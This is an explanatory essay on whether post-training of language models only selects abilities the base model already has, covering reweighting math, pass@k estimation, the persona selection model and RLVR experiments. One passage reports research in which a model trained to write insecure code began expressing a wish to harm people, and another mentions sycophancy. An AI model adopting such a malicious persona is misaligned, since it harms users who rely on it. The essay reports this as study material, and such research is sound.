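# Capability gains in post-training that selection from the base model cannot explain

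## What does it mean to say that post-training only selects?

Developers build a large language model in two phases. In pre-training, they train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words of web pages, books and code, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows. It turns the base model into a system that answers questions, follows instructions and works through problems, and it often raises mathematics and coding test scores steeply.

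One explanation of that rise, the selection account, is that the base model could already produce the good answers, mixed in with many bad ones, and post-training only makes the good ones more likely.

Whether post-training only selects matters to developers who test models for dangerous abilities. If the base model limits what post-training can produce, thorough testing of the base model shows what later versions could do, including versions nobody has trained yet. If it does not, each round of training needs its own tests. The question has also become more pressing in the past few years. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, describes a trend towards far more computation at every stage of post-training, with a growing share going to reinforcement learning.

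### From tokens to answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so two runs on the same prompt can produce different answers. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The selection account is a claim about the resulting probability distribution over whole texts.

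Lambert gives the example of the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then adds the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as if the document were a list of office-holders. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models name the right president, but they produce different kinds of document.

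Good prediction takes more than recall, though. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network needs the algorithm for long multiplication to correctly continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. They also describe getting a rudimentary assistant out of a base model without further training, by placing the user's request inside a transcript of a conversation with a helpful assistant and having the model write the next turn. One such prompt, from 2021, opened with fourteen sample conversations. The transcript makes helpful replies the likely continuation without changing the network's parameters. On the selection account, post-training has much the same effect but makes it permanent.

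### What each kind of post-training changes

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with example answers. It raises the probability of each token in the example, which is the pre-training objective applied to a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. Lambert credits this stage with teaching the question-and-answer format.

Preference training starts with judgments, from people or another model, about which of two answers is better. Developers then fit a reward model to predict those judgments. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the pairs.

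Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human judgment with an automatic check. The model generates attempts at a maths or coding problem, a program checks the final answer or runs the unit tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This requires no worked solutions, but if no attempt succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce.

In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs or probabilities of another model, usually a stronger one, so the good answers come from outside the student.

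For training with a penalty, reweighting has an exact form. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the best possible outcome as

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the base model's probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $R$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z$ rescales everything to sum to one. Suppose that correct answers have a 1% chance in the base model and earn a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the correct answers end up with about 60% of the probability. With $\beta$ at 0.1 they get more than 99%. So a very large jump in a test score is compatible with pure reweighting. An answer with a base probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the reward, but language models give nearly every string of tokens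 some tiny probability, and any useful version of the claim has to say how many samples count as a fair search.

A real training run only approximates this formula, because it adjusts parameters that all prompts share. The result also depends on the training method. In controlled runs, *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) found that DPO stayed close to the base model's internal geometry for two behaviours (repetition and sycophancy), while supervised fine-tuning quickly moved away from it.

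Li and Liu argue that knowing whether a model was trained with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning does not settle whether training selected existing behaviour or created new behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can bring in behaviour that the base model rarely or never produces, and reinforcement learning under a tight penalty may only reweight behaviour the base model already produces. A higher score is not enough to distinguish selection from creation either.

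### Selecting what?

Advocates of the account have meant different things by it. *LIMA* (2023) proposed what became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment training teaches it which format to use with users. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) called this an over-simplification at best. It found that performance in mathematics, coding and multi-step question answering kept improving as a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning teaches only format. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributed part of the problem to undefined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". It proposed measuring instead the length of the shortest program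 that reaches a given score on a task, given access to a model's weights.

On a broader version of this view, post-training draws out not just format but any valuable behaviour latent in the base model, including long chains of reasoning. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares a base model to a Formula 1 car at the start of the season, when the chassis and engine are mostly fixed but the team can still gain a lot of speed by improving everything else. Its example is OLMoE, an open model whose average score on its developers' post-training tests rose from 35 to 48 between two releases, while most of the pre-training stayed the same. The rise shows that the first release left a lot of the base model's ability unused, but it doesn't rule out that the second release also added something new.

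Post-training can select for format, behaviour or character, and it helps to distinguish three levels of selection: the persona, the solution strategy and the complete answer. A question from the 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition, shows the difference: how many pairs of integers x and y, each between −100 and 100, satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0? *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses 128 samples to estimate a base model's chance of answering this question correctly.

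The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), so every solution has 4x = 3y or 3x = −2y. The equation 4x = 3y gives 51 pairs and 3x = −2y gives 67. The pair (0, 0) satisfies both, so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117.

A base model's text can fail here in several ways. It may not attempt the problem at all, because another exam question or a forum post asking for help is also a plausible continuation. This is a failure of persona, since the user needs the text of a competent person solving the problem. With the right persona, the text can follow different strategies, such as factoring by hand or writing a short program that tries all 40,401 pairs. Even with the right persona and a sound strategy, it can contain a mistake, such as counting (0, 0) twice and giving 118.

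Suppose that after post-training the model factors the expression, counts correctly and gives 117 nearly every time. Whether selection explains the gain depends on what the base model's 128 samples contained.

| Found in the base model's samples | Persona | Strategy | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few full, correct solutions by factoring | selected | selected | selected |
| Competent attempts that factor, all with a wrong count | selected | selected | not found before |
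| Competent attempts, none of which factors | selected | not found before | not found before |

A correct complete answer already contains a strategy and a persona, so selection at the answer grain implies selection at the other two. The reverse does not hold. This makes the answer grain much the strongest claim, and evidence that post-training picks out a persona lends it little support. (Some care is needed with the samples as well. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would hit 117 at least once in 128 tries about 12% of the time. A right number is not yet a right solution.)

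At the level of answers, the selection account describes a method researchers use deliberately. They sample many attempts, keep the reasoning that worked, and train the model on it, so that it succeeds on the first try where it used to need many. *Neural Thickets* (2026) interprets its results the same way, as post-training that sharpens skills already latent in the pre-trained model.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews an experiment that bears on selection at the level of strategies. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, with rewards handed out at random. Its accuracy on the 500-problem MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they cannot have taught the model any. One explanation is that training amplified the model's existing habit of reasoning in the style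 of computer code, which would be selection of a strategy. But the model may also have seen the problems in pre-training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers attribute the effect to the strength of the starting model. The gains largely vanished on the AIME 2025 problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about harder mathematics.

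*Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that true rewards steered the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B away from code and towards reasoning in ordinary language, while random rewards barely changed how often it used code. An 8B Llama model almost never wrote code before or after training. These results are consistent with training changing how often each model uses strategies it already has, but they come from a handful of small models.

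### The persona selection model

The best-known version of the account works at the coarsest grain. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, published it in February 2026 and claim no originality for the idea, only for naming it and collecting the evidence. The formal statement of *the persona selection model* has four parts:

- Pre-training gives the network a distribution over personas: real people, fictional characters, AI systems from fiction and so on.
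- Post-training updates that distribution, with each training example as evidence. Hypotheses about "the Assistant" that predicted the example's response gain weight, and hypotheses that predicted the opposite lose it.
- What comes out is still a distribution, so the conversation at hand can shift which Assistant appears.
- To predict what an AI assistant will do, ask what the Assistant character would do.

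Selection explains some otherwise odd results. Researchers who trained a model to slip security holes into code found that it also began to express a wish to harm people. If training in effect selects a character that would write such code, it may select a malicious one, along with that character's other traits. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

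Studies of the training process itself point to the same conclusion. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits, using early pre-training checkpoints. These directions still steered the finished, post-trained model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tried to tie chosen values to a persona from the first token of pre-training. At the end of pre-training, that model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference within the noise. Most of the gap appeared only after supervised fine-tuning, as one would expect if post-training elicits a character that pre-training has prepared.

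In the LessWrong comments on *the persona selection model*, one reader raised the fair objection that the theory would have fitted the opposite behavioural results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than wicked, so a model that stayed benign after training on such code would also have seemed to confirm the theory. Marks answered that the training examples look deliberate, and pointed to a cleaner case in which training on archaic bird names led a model to answer as if it were the 19th century. The reader conceded that this case is harder to explain away, but still wanted predictions made in advance.

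The theory claims less than its name suggests. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, places the refinements of post-training "roughly within the space of existing personas". It expresses confidence that this is an important part of how current assistants behave, and less confidence that it is the whole explanation. The full statement of the theory explicitly allows post-training to teach new capabilities. For example, no persona in the pre-training data knows Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, so the model learns it in post-training, and the theory treats this as learning that the Assistant knows the syntax. A model that could factor numbers only after post-training would also be consistent with the theory, as long as its text still read like the work of a recognisable character.

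Marks and colleagues discuss the stronger idea that post-training only elicits abilities the base model already has, and say it is very poorly understood whether this is true. They contrast two findings. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pre-training data, while the small models in Donoway and colleagues (2025) seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues also reject the strictest reading, that a post-trained model is still a pure predictor that has taken some evidence into account. In one of their tests, the text describes a coin flip where heads leads to a harmless probability exercise and tails to a script for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%, even though the text was in the user's voice. Over many such pairs of tasks, its base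 model mostly stayed near 50%.

The largest open question is how much the scale of post-training matters. Reinforcement learning can build ability with nothing to select from, as when networks with random starting parameters reached superhuman play at chess and Go without any human games. Marks and colleagues think post-training can probably teach language models new behaviours from scratch too, and that massively larger post-training would give more room for this and leave models less like their base. They had not noticed the persona picture becoming any less useful for predicting assistants' behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an intuition and they report no measurement. In the LessWrong thread, a reader sympathetic to the theory expected the distinction between the Assistant and the underlying network to break down as reinforcement learning makes models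 less like text predictors. Marks asked whether the reader meant something that descends from the Assistant but resembles no persona in the pre-training data.

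## What would count as a gain that selection cannot explain?

A network that starts from random parameters and learns to play chess at a superhuman level has clearly gained an ability. It is harder to tell whether a language model has gained one in post-training, because a loose version of the selection account fits any result. But the reweighting formula makes definite predictions, and these show what a test could check.

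### The exact form of reweighting

Fix one prompt, and let $p_0$, $R$ and $\beta$ stand for the base probability, the reward and the strength of the penalty, as before. Training looks for the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$J(q)=\sum_y q(y)R(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $q$ has moved from $p_0$. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Now take the reweighting formula, $q^*(y)=p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}/Z$. Solving it for $R(y)$ and substituting into $J$ gives

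$$J(q)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $q$, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match. So no other distribution does as well as $q^*$. (Li and Liu reach the same result with a Lagrange multiplier.)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this as a belief update in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The base model is the prior, $e^{R/\beta}$ is the evidence and the trained model is the posterior. They point out that without the penalty, the best distribution puts all its probability on the highest-reward answers, and models trained that way tend to lose fluency and variety.

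Dividing $q^*$ for one answer by $q^*$ for another shows when a rare answer overtakes a common one:

$$\log\frac{q^*(a)}{q^*(b)}=\log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}+\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

The rare answer $a$ becomes more likely than the common answer $b$ when its reward advantage exceeds $\beta\log\big(p_0(b)/p_0(a)\big)$. If $a$ starts with a probability of one in a million, $b$ starts with one in ten, and $a$ earns one more point of reward, this happens once $\beta$ drops below about 0.087. At $\beta$ = 0.10, $a$ is still only a fifth as likely as $b$, and at 0.07 it is 16 times as likely. A modest change in $\beta$ can therefore look like the sudden arrival of a new skill.

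The formula also implies that two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the base model, because the last term vanishes. Suppose that 90 of every 100 correct solutions from the base model factor an equation and 10 use a short program. Rewarding only correctness, however strongly, should preserve that 9-to-1 ratio. A trained model that solves nearly every problem with a program has therefore departed from exact reweighting.

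That departure would not prove that the model gained an ability, because few training runs follow the formula closely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, removed the penalty from their runs, as several popular recipes do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early, and that the Bayesian result, which holds at convergence, only suggests what happens in practice. Without a penalty, the objective does not distinguish between equally rewarded answers, so chance can lead a run to one of two strategies that the base model already had. A useful test has to measure what the base model could already produce.

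### Why the loose version cannot fail

A language model's last step is the softmax function, which exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the total. An exponential is never zero, so every token, and therefore every string of tokens, gets some probability. This makes "the base model could already do it" true of every answer to every question, and it would be equally true of a network with random parameters. Yue and colleagues concede that, with astronomically many attempts, even drawing tokens uniformly from the dictionary would produce a correct solution. They base their argument on what base models produce in 128 or 1,024 attempts.

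A correct solution can be possible for a base model but too unlikely to reach in practice. Suppose that a solution takes 200 decisions, and that the base model gets each one right with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. The model's work would look competent step by step, but the whole solution would be right with probability $0.9^{200}$, or about 7 times in 10 billion attempts.

The smallest change to the base distribution that makes success certain is to keep only the correct answers and rescale their probabilities. If the base model succeeds with probability $p$, this moves the distribution by $\log(1/p)$ nats. In the 200-decision problem, $p = 0.9^{200}$, so the change is 200 × log(1/0.9), or about 21 nats. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues,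 2024) proves that this moves the distribution by at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$ nats, an expression that earlier papers had quoted as the exact value. The bound can be far above the true value, which never exceeds 0.69 nats when there are two equally likely outputs, however large $n$ is. For $n$ = 1,024 the bound is about 5.9 nats, and best-of-1,024 would succeed on the 200-decision problem about 7 times in 10 million.

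*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) matches a KL budget of Δ nats to $e^{\Delta}$ samples. By this conversion, about 21 nats correspond to 1.4 billion samples, which is also the average number of samples needed for one success when the base model's success probability is 1 in 1.4 billion.

The two KL figures alone do not settle the matter. KL is an average, and a distribution that moved only 5.9 nats could still solve this problem about 31% of the time if the whole shift went toward correct answers. The formula would give that distribution because it takes the reward of every possible answer as given. Training reveals the rewards only of sampled answers, and the obstacle here is that a correct answer would almost never be sampled. Resampling from the improved model after each round can greatly shorten the search, but only after some success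 or partial success.

### Support under a stated budget

Li and Liu repair the claim with *accessible support*, the behaviours a model can practically produce under finite budgets for sampling, search and training. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) calls much the same idea *effective support* and insists that the definition include the budget. Finite sampling cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one, so a statement about support is meaningless without a budget.

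The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If problem $i$ has success probability $p_i$ on a single attempt, pass@k is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^k$ over all problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 hand-written programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

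Estimating the number takes some care. The obvious method measures the success rate $\hat p$ and computes $1-(1-\hat p)^k$, but the curve is bent in such a way that noise in $\hat p$ pulls the average result down. Chen and colleagues instead draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ samples that contain no correct sample. With one success in 200 samples, this estimator puts pass@100 at 50%, while substituting the observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 39%. An evaluator who skips the correction underestimates what the base model can do, especially on the problems in dispute, which it rarely solves.

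For a behaviour to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in $k$ attempts, its probability per attempt has to be roughly $3/k$ or higher, which is 2.3% for 128 attempts and 0.3% for 1,024. Zero successes in 1,024 attempts therefore rule out probabilities much above 0.3%, but not lower ones.

The sampler's settings also belong in the budget, and they can matter more than the number of attempts. Temperature rescales the scores before the softmax, and a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. If each of the 200 decisions in the earlier example is a choice between two tokens, the right one at 0.9 and a wrong one at 0.1, then lowering the temperature to 0.6 raises the right token's probability to about 0.975. The chance of a complete solution rises from 7 in 10 billion to about 0.6%, so a batch of 128 attempts would contain a success more often than not. Always taking the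 likelier token would solve the problem every time, without any training.

If a solution has only nine decisions and the right token has probability 0.1 at each, its overall chance starts out nearly the same, at one in a billion, but temperature 0.6 makes it about 260,000 times rarer. Yue and colleagues combined that temperature with a top-p cut-off of 0.95, which keeps the likeliest tokens until they hold 95% of the probability and discards the rest. In the nine-decision case this cut-off would remove the right token, so no number of attempts would produce the solution. A base model can therefore have true zeros, but they come from the sampler settings.

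Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with 100, since variety helps more with many attempts. A base model's temperature should therefore be tuned for the $k$ at which it is tested.

Qu's experiments show that zero successes on a test do not establish that a model lacks a skill. Supervised training taught a small model, Google's Gemma-3-1B, two operations on five-digit strings (rotate the digits, add three to the first) but never a sequence that mixed them. The model failed all 64 attempts on each of 150 held-out mixed sequences. Reinforcement learning then raised its single-attempt success rate to 47.6%. However, Qu found in the training logs that before reinforcement learning the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If the held-out problems were equally hard, a test of 150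 would show no successes about 64% of the time. Two other small models given the same training also started from zero on the held-out set, and neither improved.

Researchers can also study events that are too rare to find by plain sampling. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution that produces the rare event often, then corrects for the difference by weighting each draw. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tests such methods on outputs with probabilities below one over the sampling budget, where plain counting nearly always returns zero. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches unusual completions by editing a text repeatedly and accepting or rejecting each edit. To test whether selection could explain a gain, researchers can sample from the trained model and weight each correct answer by the ratio of its base probability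 to its trained probability. The average over all samples estimates how often the base model would have produced such answers, even if the rate is one in 10 billion. The estimate will tend to be low because it counts only the routes that the trained model uses, and a few answers with large ratios can dominate it.

### Four regimes, and one doubtful border

Li and Liu sort behaviours into four regimes, according to how the base model stands to them before post-training.

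| Regime | In the base model | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Covered behaviour | Ordinary sampling produces it reliably, as with many formats and styles | Demonstrations or rewards, with similar results |
| Rare tail | One attempt seldom shows it, many attempts do | A reward or checker that picks out the rare successes |
| Barrier | It lies behind a run of unlikely or unstable intermediate steps | Search, rewards for intermediate steps, tools |
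| Unsupported | It has no probability | New data, stronger pre-training, other sources of information |

In the rare-tail regime, when reinforcement learning beats supervised fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations, the advantage may come from the checker that spotted the rare successes. Li and Liu say it is fairer to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on samples that a checker or a search has already selected.

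Strictly speaking, the last regime is empty for a language model, because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. Li and Liu treat this regime as a limiting case and use "unsupported" to mean unreachable for a given model, budget and training process.

The distinction between tail and barrier is harder to defend. Li and Liu say a complete tail behaviour could appear under a large enough sampling budget, while a barrier requires the model to get through a series of low-probability states first. But every long answer is a series of states, and its probability is the product of their probabilities. The 200-decision solution is therefore in the tail if the budget is 10 billion attempts, but behind a barrier if it is 1,024. Li and Liu accept that the regions depend on the base model, the sampler, the evaluation signal and the compute budget.

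A natural border could still exist if problems fell into two groups, some solvable in a few thousand attempts and the rest unsolvable in any number. The pass@k curve would then flatten after the first group was solved, but many measured curves do not. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) starts from the finding that the average failure measure falls as a power of $k$, and proves that this happens if and only if the distribution of single-attempt success rates follows a power law near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the corresponding rule for the share of unsolved problems, which shrinks in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$. With an α of 0.3, every tenfold increase in attempts halves that share, so no value of $k$ is a natural place to draw a line. Evidence at very large $k$ takes a lot of sampling, though. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large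 Language Models* (2025) needed 10,000 real samples per problem to check its forecasts, and even that is too few to detect a group of problems with success rates near one in a billion.

Problems do differ in how their difficulty is spread along the solution. Qu proposes measuring this with a *handoff curve*, which records how often the model completes a verified solution when given its first $t$ steps. For the 200-decision problem, each extra step supplied improves the odds by the same factor, and the model has about a 10% chance of finishing once it has 178 steps. For a problem with one improbable insight and otherwise routine work, the curve stays near zero until the insight is supplied and then jumps. Two solutions with equal total probability can therefore have quite different curves, regardless of the sampling budget. The curve also depends on which verified solution the experimenter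 picks.

The remedy also depends on feedback. If a checker can confirm every step, a model can retry one step at a time, and the nine-decision problem takes about 90 tries instead of a billion. So "barrier" describes a problem together with a way of training on it, and applying the term to the base model alone only restates the budget.

### The controls a counterexample needs

A claimed gain must pass three checks before we can conclude that selecting among the base model's complete answers cannot explain it. The errors these checks catch can make the unexplained gain look larger or smaller than it is.

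The first evidence needed is the base model's pass@k at large $k$, with the sampler settings stated. Qu recommends fixing the thresholds before post-training and varying them afterwards, but acknowledges having no principled way to choose them. The number of attempts sampled during training is a sensible reference point. The runs by Yue and colleagues drew 8 attempts for each of 128 prompts at every step, so 1,000 steps would use about a million attempts. A base model that fails a problem 128 times has had much less opportunity to show what it can do.

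Recent work still relies on this comparison alone. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) argues that if fine-tuning only sharpened existing abilities, the trained model's pass@k curve would eventually meet the base model's. It reports a large gap up to very large $k$ and concludes that the trained model is fundamentally more capable. The gap is good evidence that training widened effective support at those budgets, but it does not rule out reweighting. If pure reweighting raised the chance of success on a problem from one in a million to one in a hundred, then at $k$ = 1,024 the base model would solve it 0.1% of the time and the trained model almost always.

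The base model should also get a decent prompt. Yue and colleagues deliberately gave their base models no worked examples, to keep the comparison clean, and the models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text. That choice was conservative for their purpose, since they wanted to show that base models catch up anyway, but it would unfairly favor a claim that post-training added a new ability. Suppose that the base model treats the prompt as a problem to solve only one time in 20, and that it succeeds once in 250 serious attempts. With a prompt that always elicits a serious attempt, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one of 128 attempts right. Without such a prompt, the chance is about 2.5%. The prompt should supply only the format and the setting, because examples that demonstrate the method being tested add information that the base model may have lacked.

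Lucky guesses have the opposite effect and make the base model look better than it is. On an AIME problem, 1,024 blind guesses include the right answer 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore count an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, a measure they call CoT-Pass@K. Under this stricter measure, the base model's lead at large $k$ on two AIME exams disappeared. Because they could not read every solution, they had an 8-billion-parameter model judge the reasoning several times, and they compared the results when they required one approval, a majority or unanimous approval.

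A large $k$ amplifies the judge's mistakes as well as luck. If a base model produces 50 flawed solutions with the right final answer, a judge that wrongly approves 2% of them will approve at least one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand for the AIME 2024 problems that the base model solved in under 5% of attempts, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. This is some evidence that the base model can reason its way to the answers, but the sample is very small. Code is a safer test, because a flawed program almost never passes a full set of unit tests by accident.

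Even a gain that passes these checks needs an explanation of where the new information came from. Picking out the correct 200-decision solutions takes 21 nats, or about 30 bits. A worked solution from a teacher can supply all of them at once. A pass-or-fail verdict on a random attempt supplies almost nothing, because the verdict is nearly always "fail", and it takes some 45 million verdicts to add up to one bit. If the model solves a problem half the time, each verdict supplies a full bit. When training uses verdicts alone, the gain must therefore have drawn on something richer, such as easier problems whose lessons carry over, credit for partial progress, feedback from a tool, or successes on the training prompts that the held-out test missed, as with Gemma. Identifying the source, removing it and seeing the gain vanish makes a much stronger case than a wide gap between two pass@k curves.

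## How much of the gain from reinforcement learning is selection?

The main evidence that reinforcement learning selects comes from giving the starting models more attempts. Yue and colleagues compared open models that other groups had trained with verifiable rewards to the models they started from. The mathematics comparisons covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on six tests ranging from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to the 2024 AIME. In these comparisons, reinforcement learning started directly from the base model. The coding and visual comparisons started from models that already had some post-training, so they are weaker evidence about what base models contain.

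### The curves cross

With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. As *k* grew, the untrained models caught up and then overtook them, somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. A model trained with a stronger recipe started nearly 30 points above its base model on AIME 2024 and still fell behind within 1,024 attempts. Code and visual reasoning showed the same pattern. (A model distilled from a stronger teacher did not: it stayed above its base model throughout.)

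The two models also solved largely the same problems, as selection among complete answers predicts. On AIME 2024, the trained 7B model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved 23, including all 19. In one block of coding problems, the starting model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems, holding out another 821, and measured pass@1 and pass@256 as training went on.

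| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

From step 150 to step 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but by only 3 points on the held-out problems. Most of the late improvement was therefore specific to the training problems. Most of the held-out gain came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than one point.

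The same experiments cast some doubt on the claim that base models always overtake trained ones. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms. Models trained with three of them slightly beat the base model on held-out pass@256, and models trained with any of the six beat it on MATH-500, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. These margins are tiny, but they suggest that, at least in this setup, coverage hardly changes at first and shrinks with further training.

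The reweighting formula does not predict shrinking coverage, either. When correct answers are rewarded, the formula never lowers their total probability on a prompt, and pass@*k* on that prompt rises with this probability at every *k*. If training followed the formula on every prompt, the trained model's pass@*k* curve could not cross below the base model's.

The pass@k curves of the base and trained models can cross when some problems gain and others lose. Suppose a base model solves 50 problems half the time and another 50 problems 5% of the time. After training, it always solves the first 50, solves 40 of the others 10% of the time, and never solves the last 10. Pass@1 rises from 27.5% to 54%, while pass@128 falls from almost 100% to 90%. The crossing therefore shows that training damaged some abilities as it strengthened others. The overlap between the problems the two models solve is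 better evidence for selection than the crossing is.

One possible cause of the damage is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of these runs. It scores each attempt against the average for a group of attempts at the same prompt. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem and makes eight attempts, all eight fail 92% of the time. Every score is then zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Updates from easier prompts still change the shared parameters and can lower that 1% chance. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly attributes the damage to training that commits to a wrong mode after too few samples, and recommends preserving variety on prompts where success is rare.

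Two experiments by Yue and colleagues fit this explanation. Raising the number of attempts per prompt from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@128, although that run was shorter. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's also helped a little but didn't close the gap, so the model had lost more than sampling randomness.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossing on a newer model, Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning raised the model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The book concludes that training lets the model solve essentially no problems that the base model couldn't already solve. Average pass@64 cannot support that conclusion, because problems gained and problems lost cancel out.

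### Were the solutions already there?

A correct final answer can come from bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues also read the solutions to the hardest problems, which a model solved in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did for 23 of 25. On a visual test, both models did for 7 of 8. Yue and colleagues also removed 12 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems because the base model could sometimes guess the answer without reasoning, and the curves still crossed on the remaining 18.

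Yue and colleagues may have judged the base model's reasoning leniently. They print two of its solutions as examples of correct reasoning. The first solves a problem about how many of 900 residents own all four of a set of objects. Its last calculation uses the right equation but gives 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 + 468 as 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel out, so the answer, 73, is right. The second solution, about filling a grid with digits, is sound. Both show real mathematical ability in the base model, but the first would not pass a strict check of the reasoning.

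The other argument uses perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. For an answer $y$ of *T* tokens to a prompt $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=P(y\mid x)^{-1/T}$$

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in a text. Its lowest possible value is 1, when the model gives every token a probability of 1. Yue and colleagues picked two AIME 2024 problems, drew 16 answers to each from the base model and 16 from the trained model, and computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The perplexities of the trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers. They concluded that the base model was highly likely to generate such answers.

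Low perplexity can't show that much because it doesn't measure the total probability of all correct answers, which is what matters. A 1,000-token answer with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 1 in 10⁷⁹, so nobody will ever sample that exact text from the base model. The same is true of any particular answer the base model itself writes.

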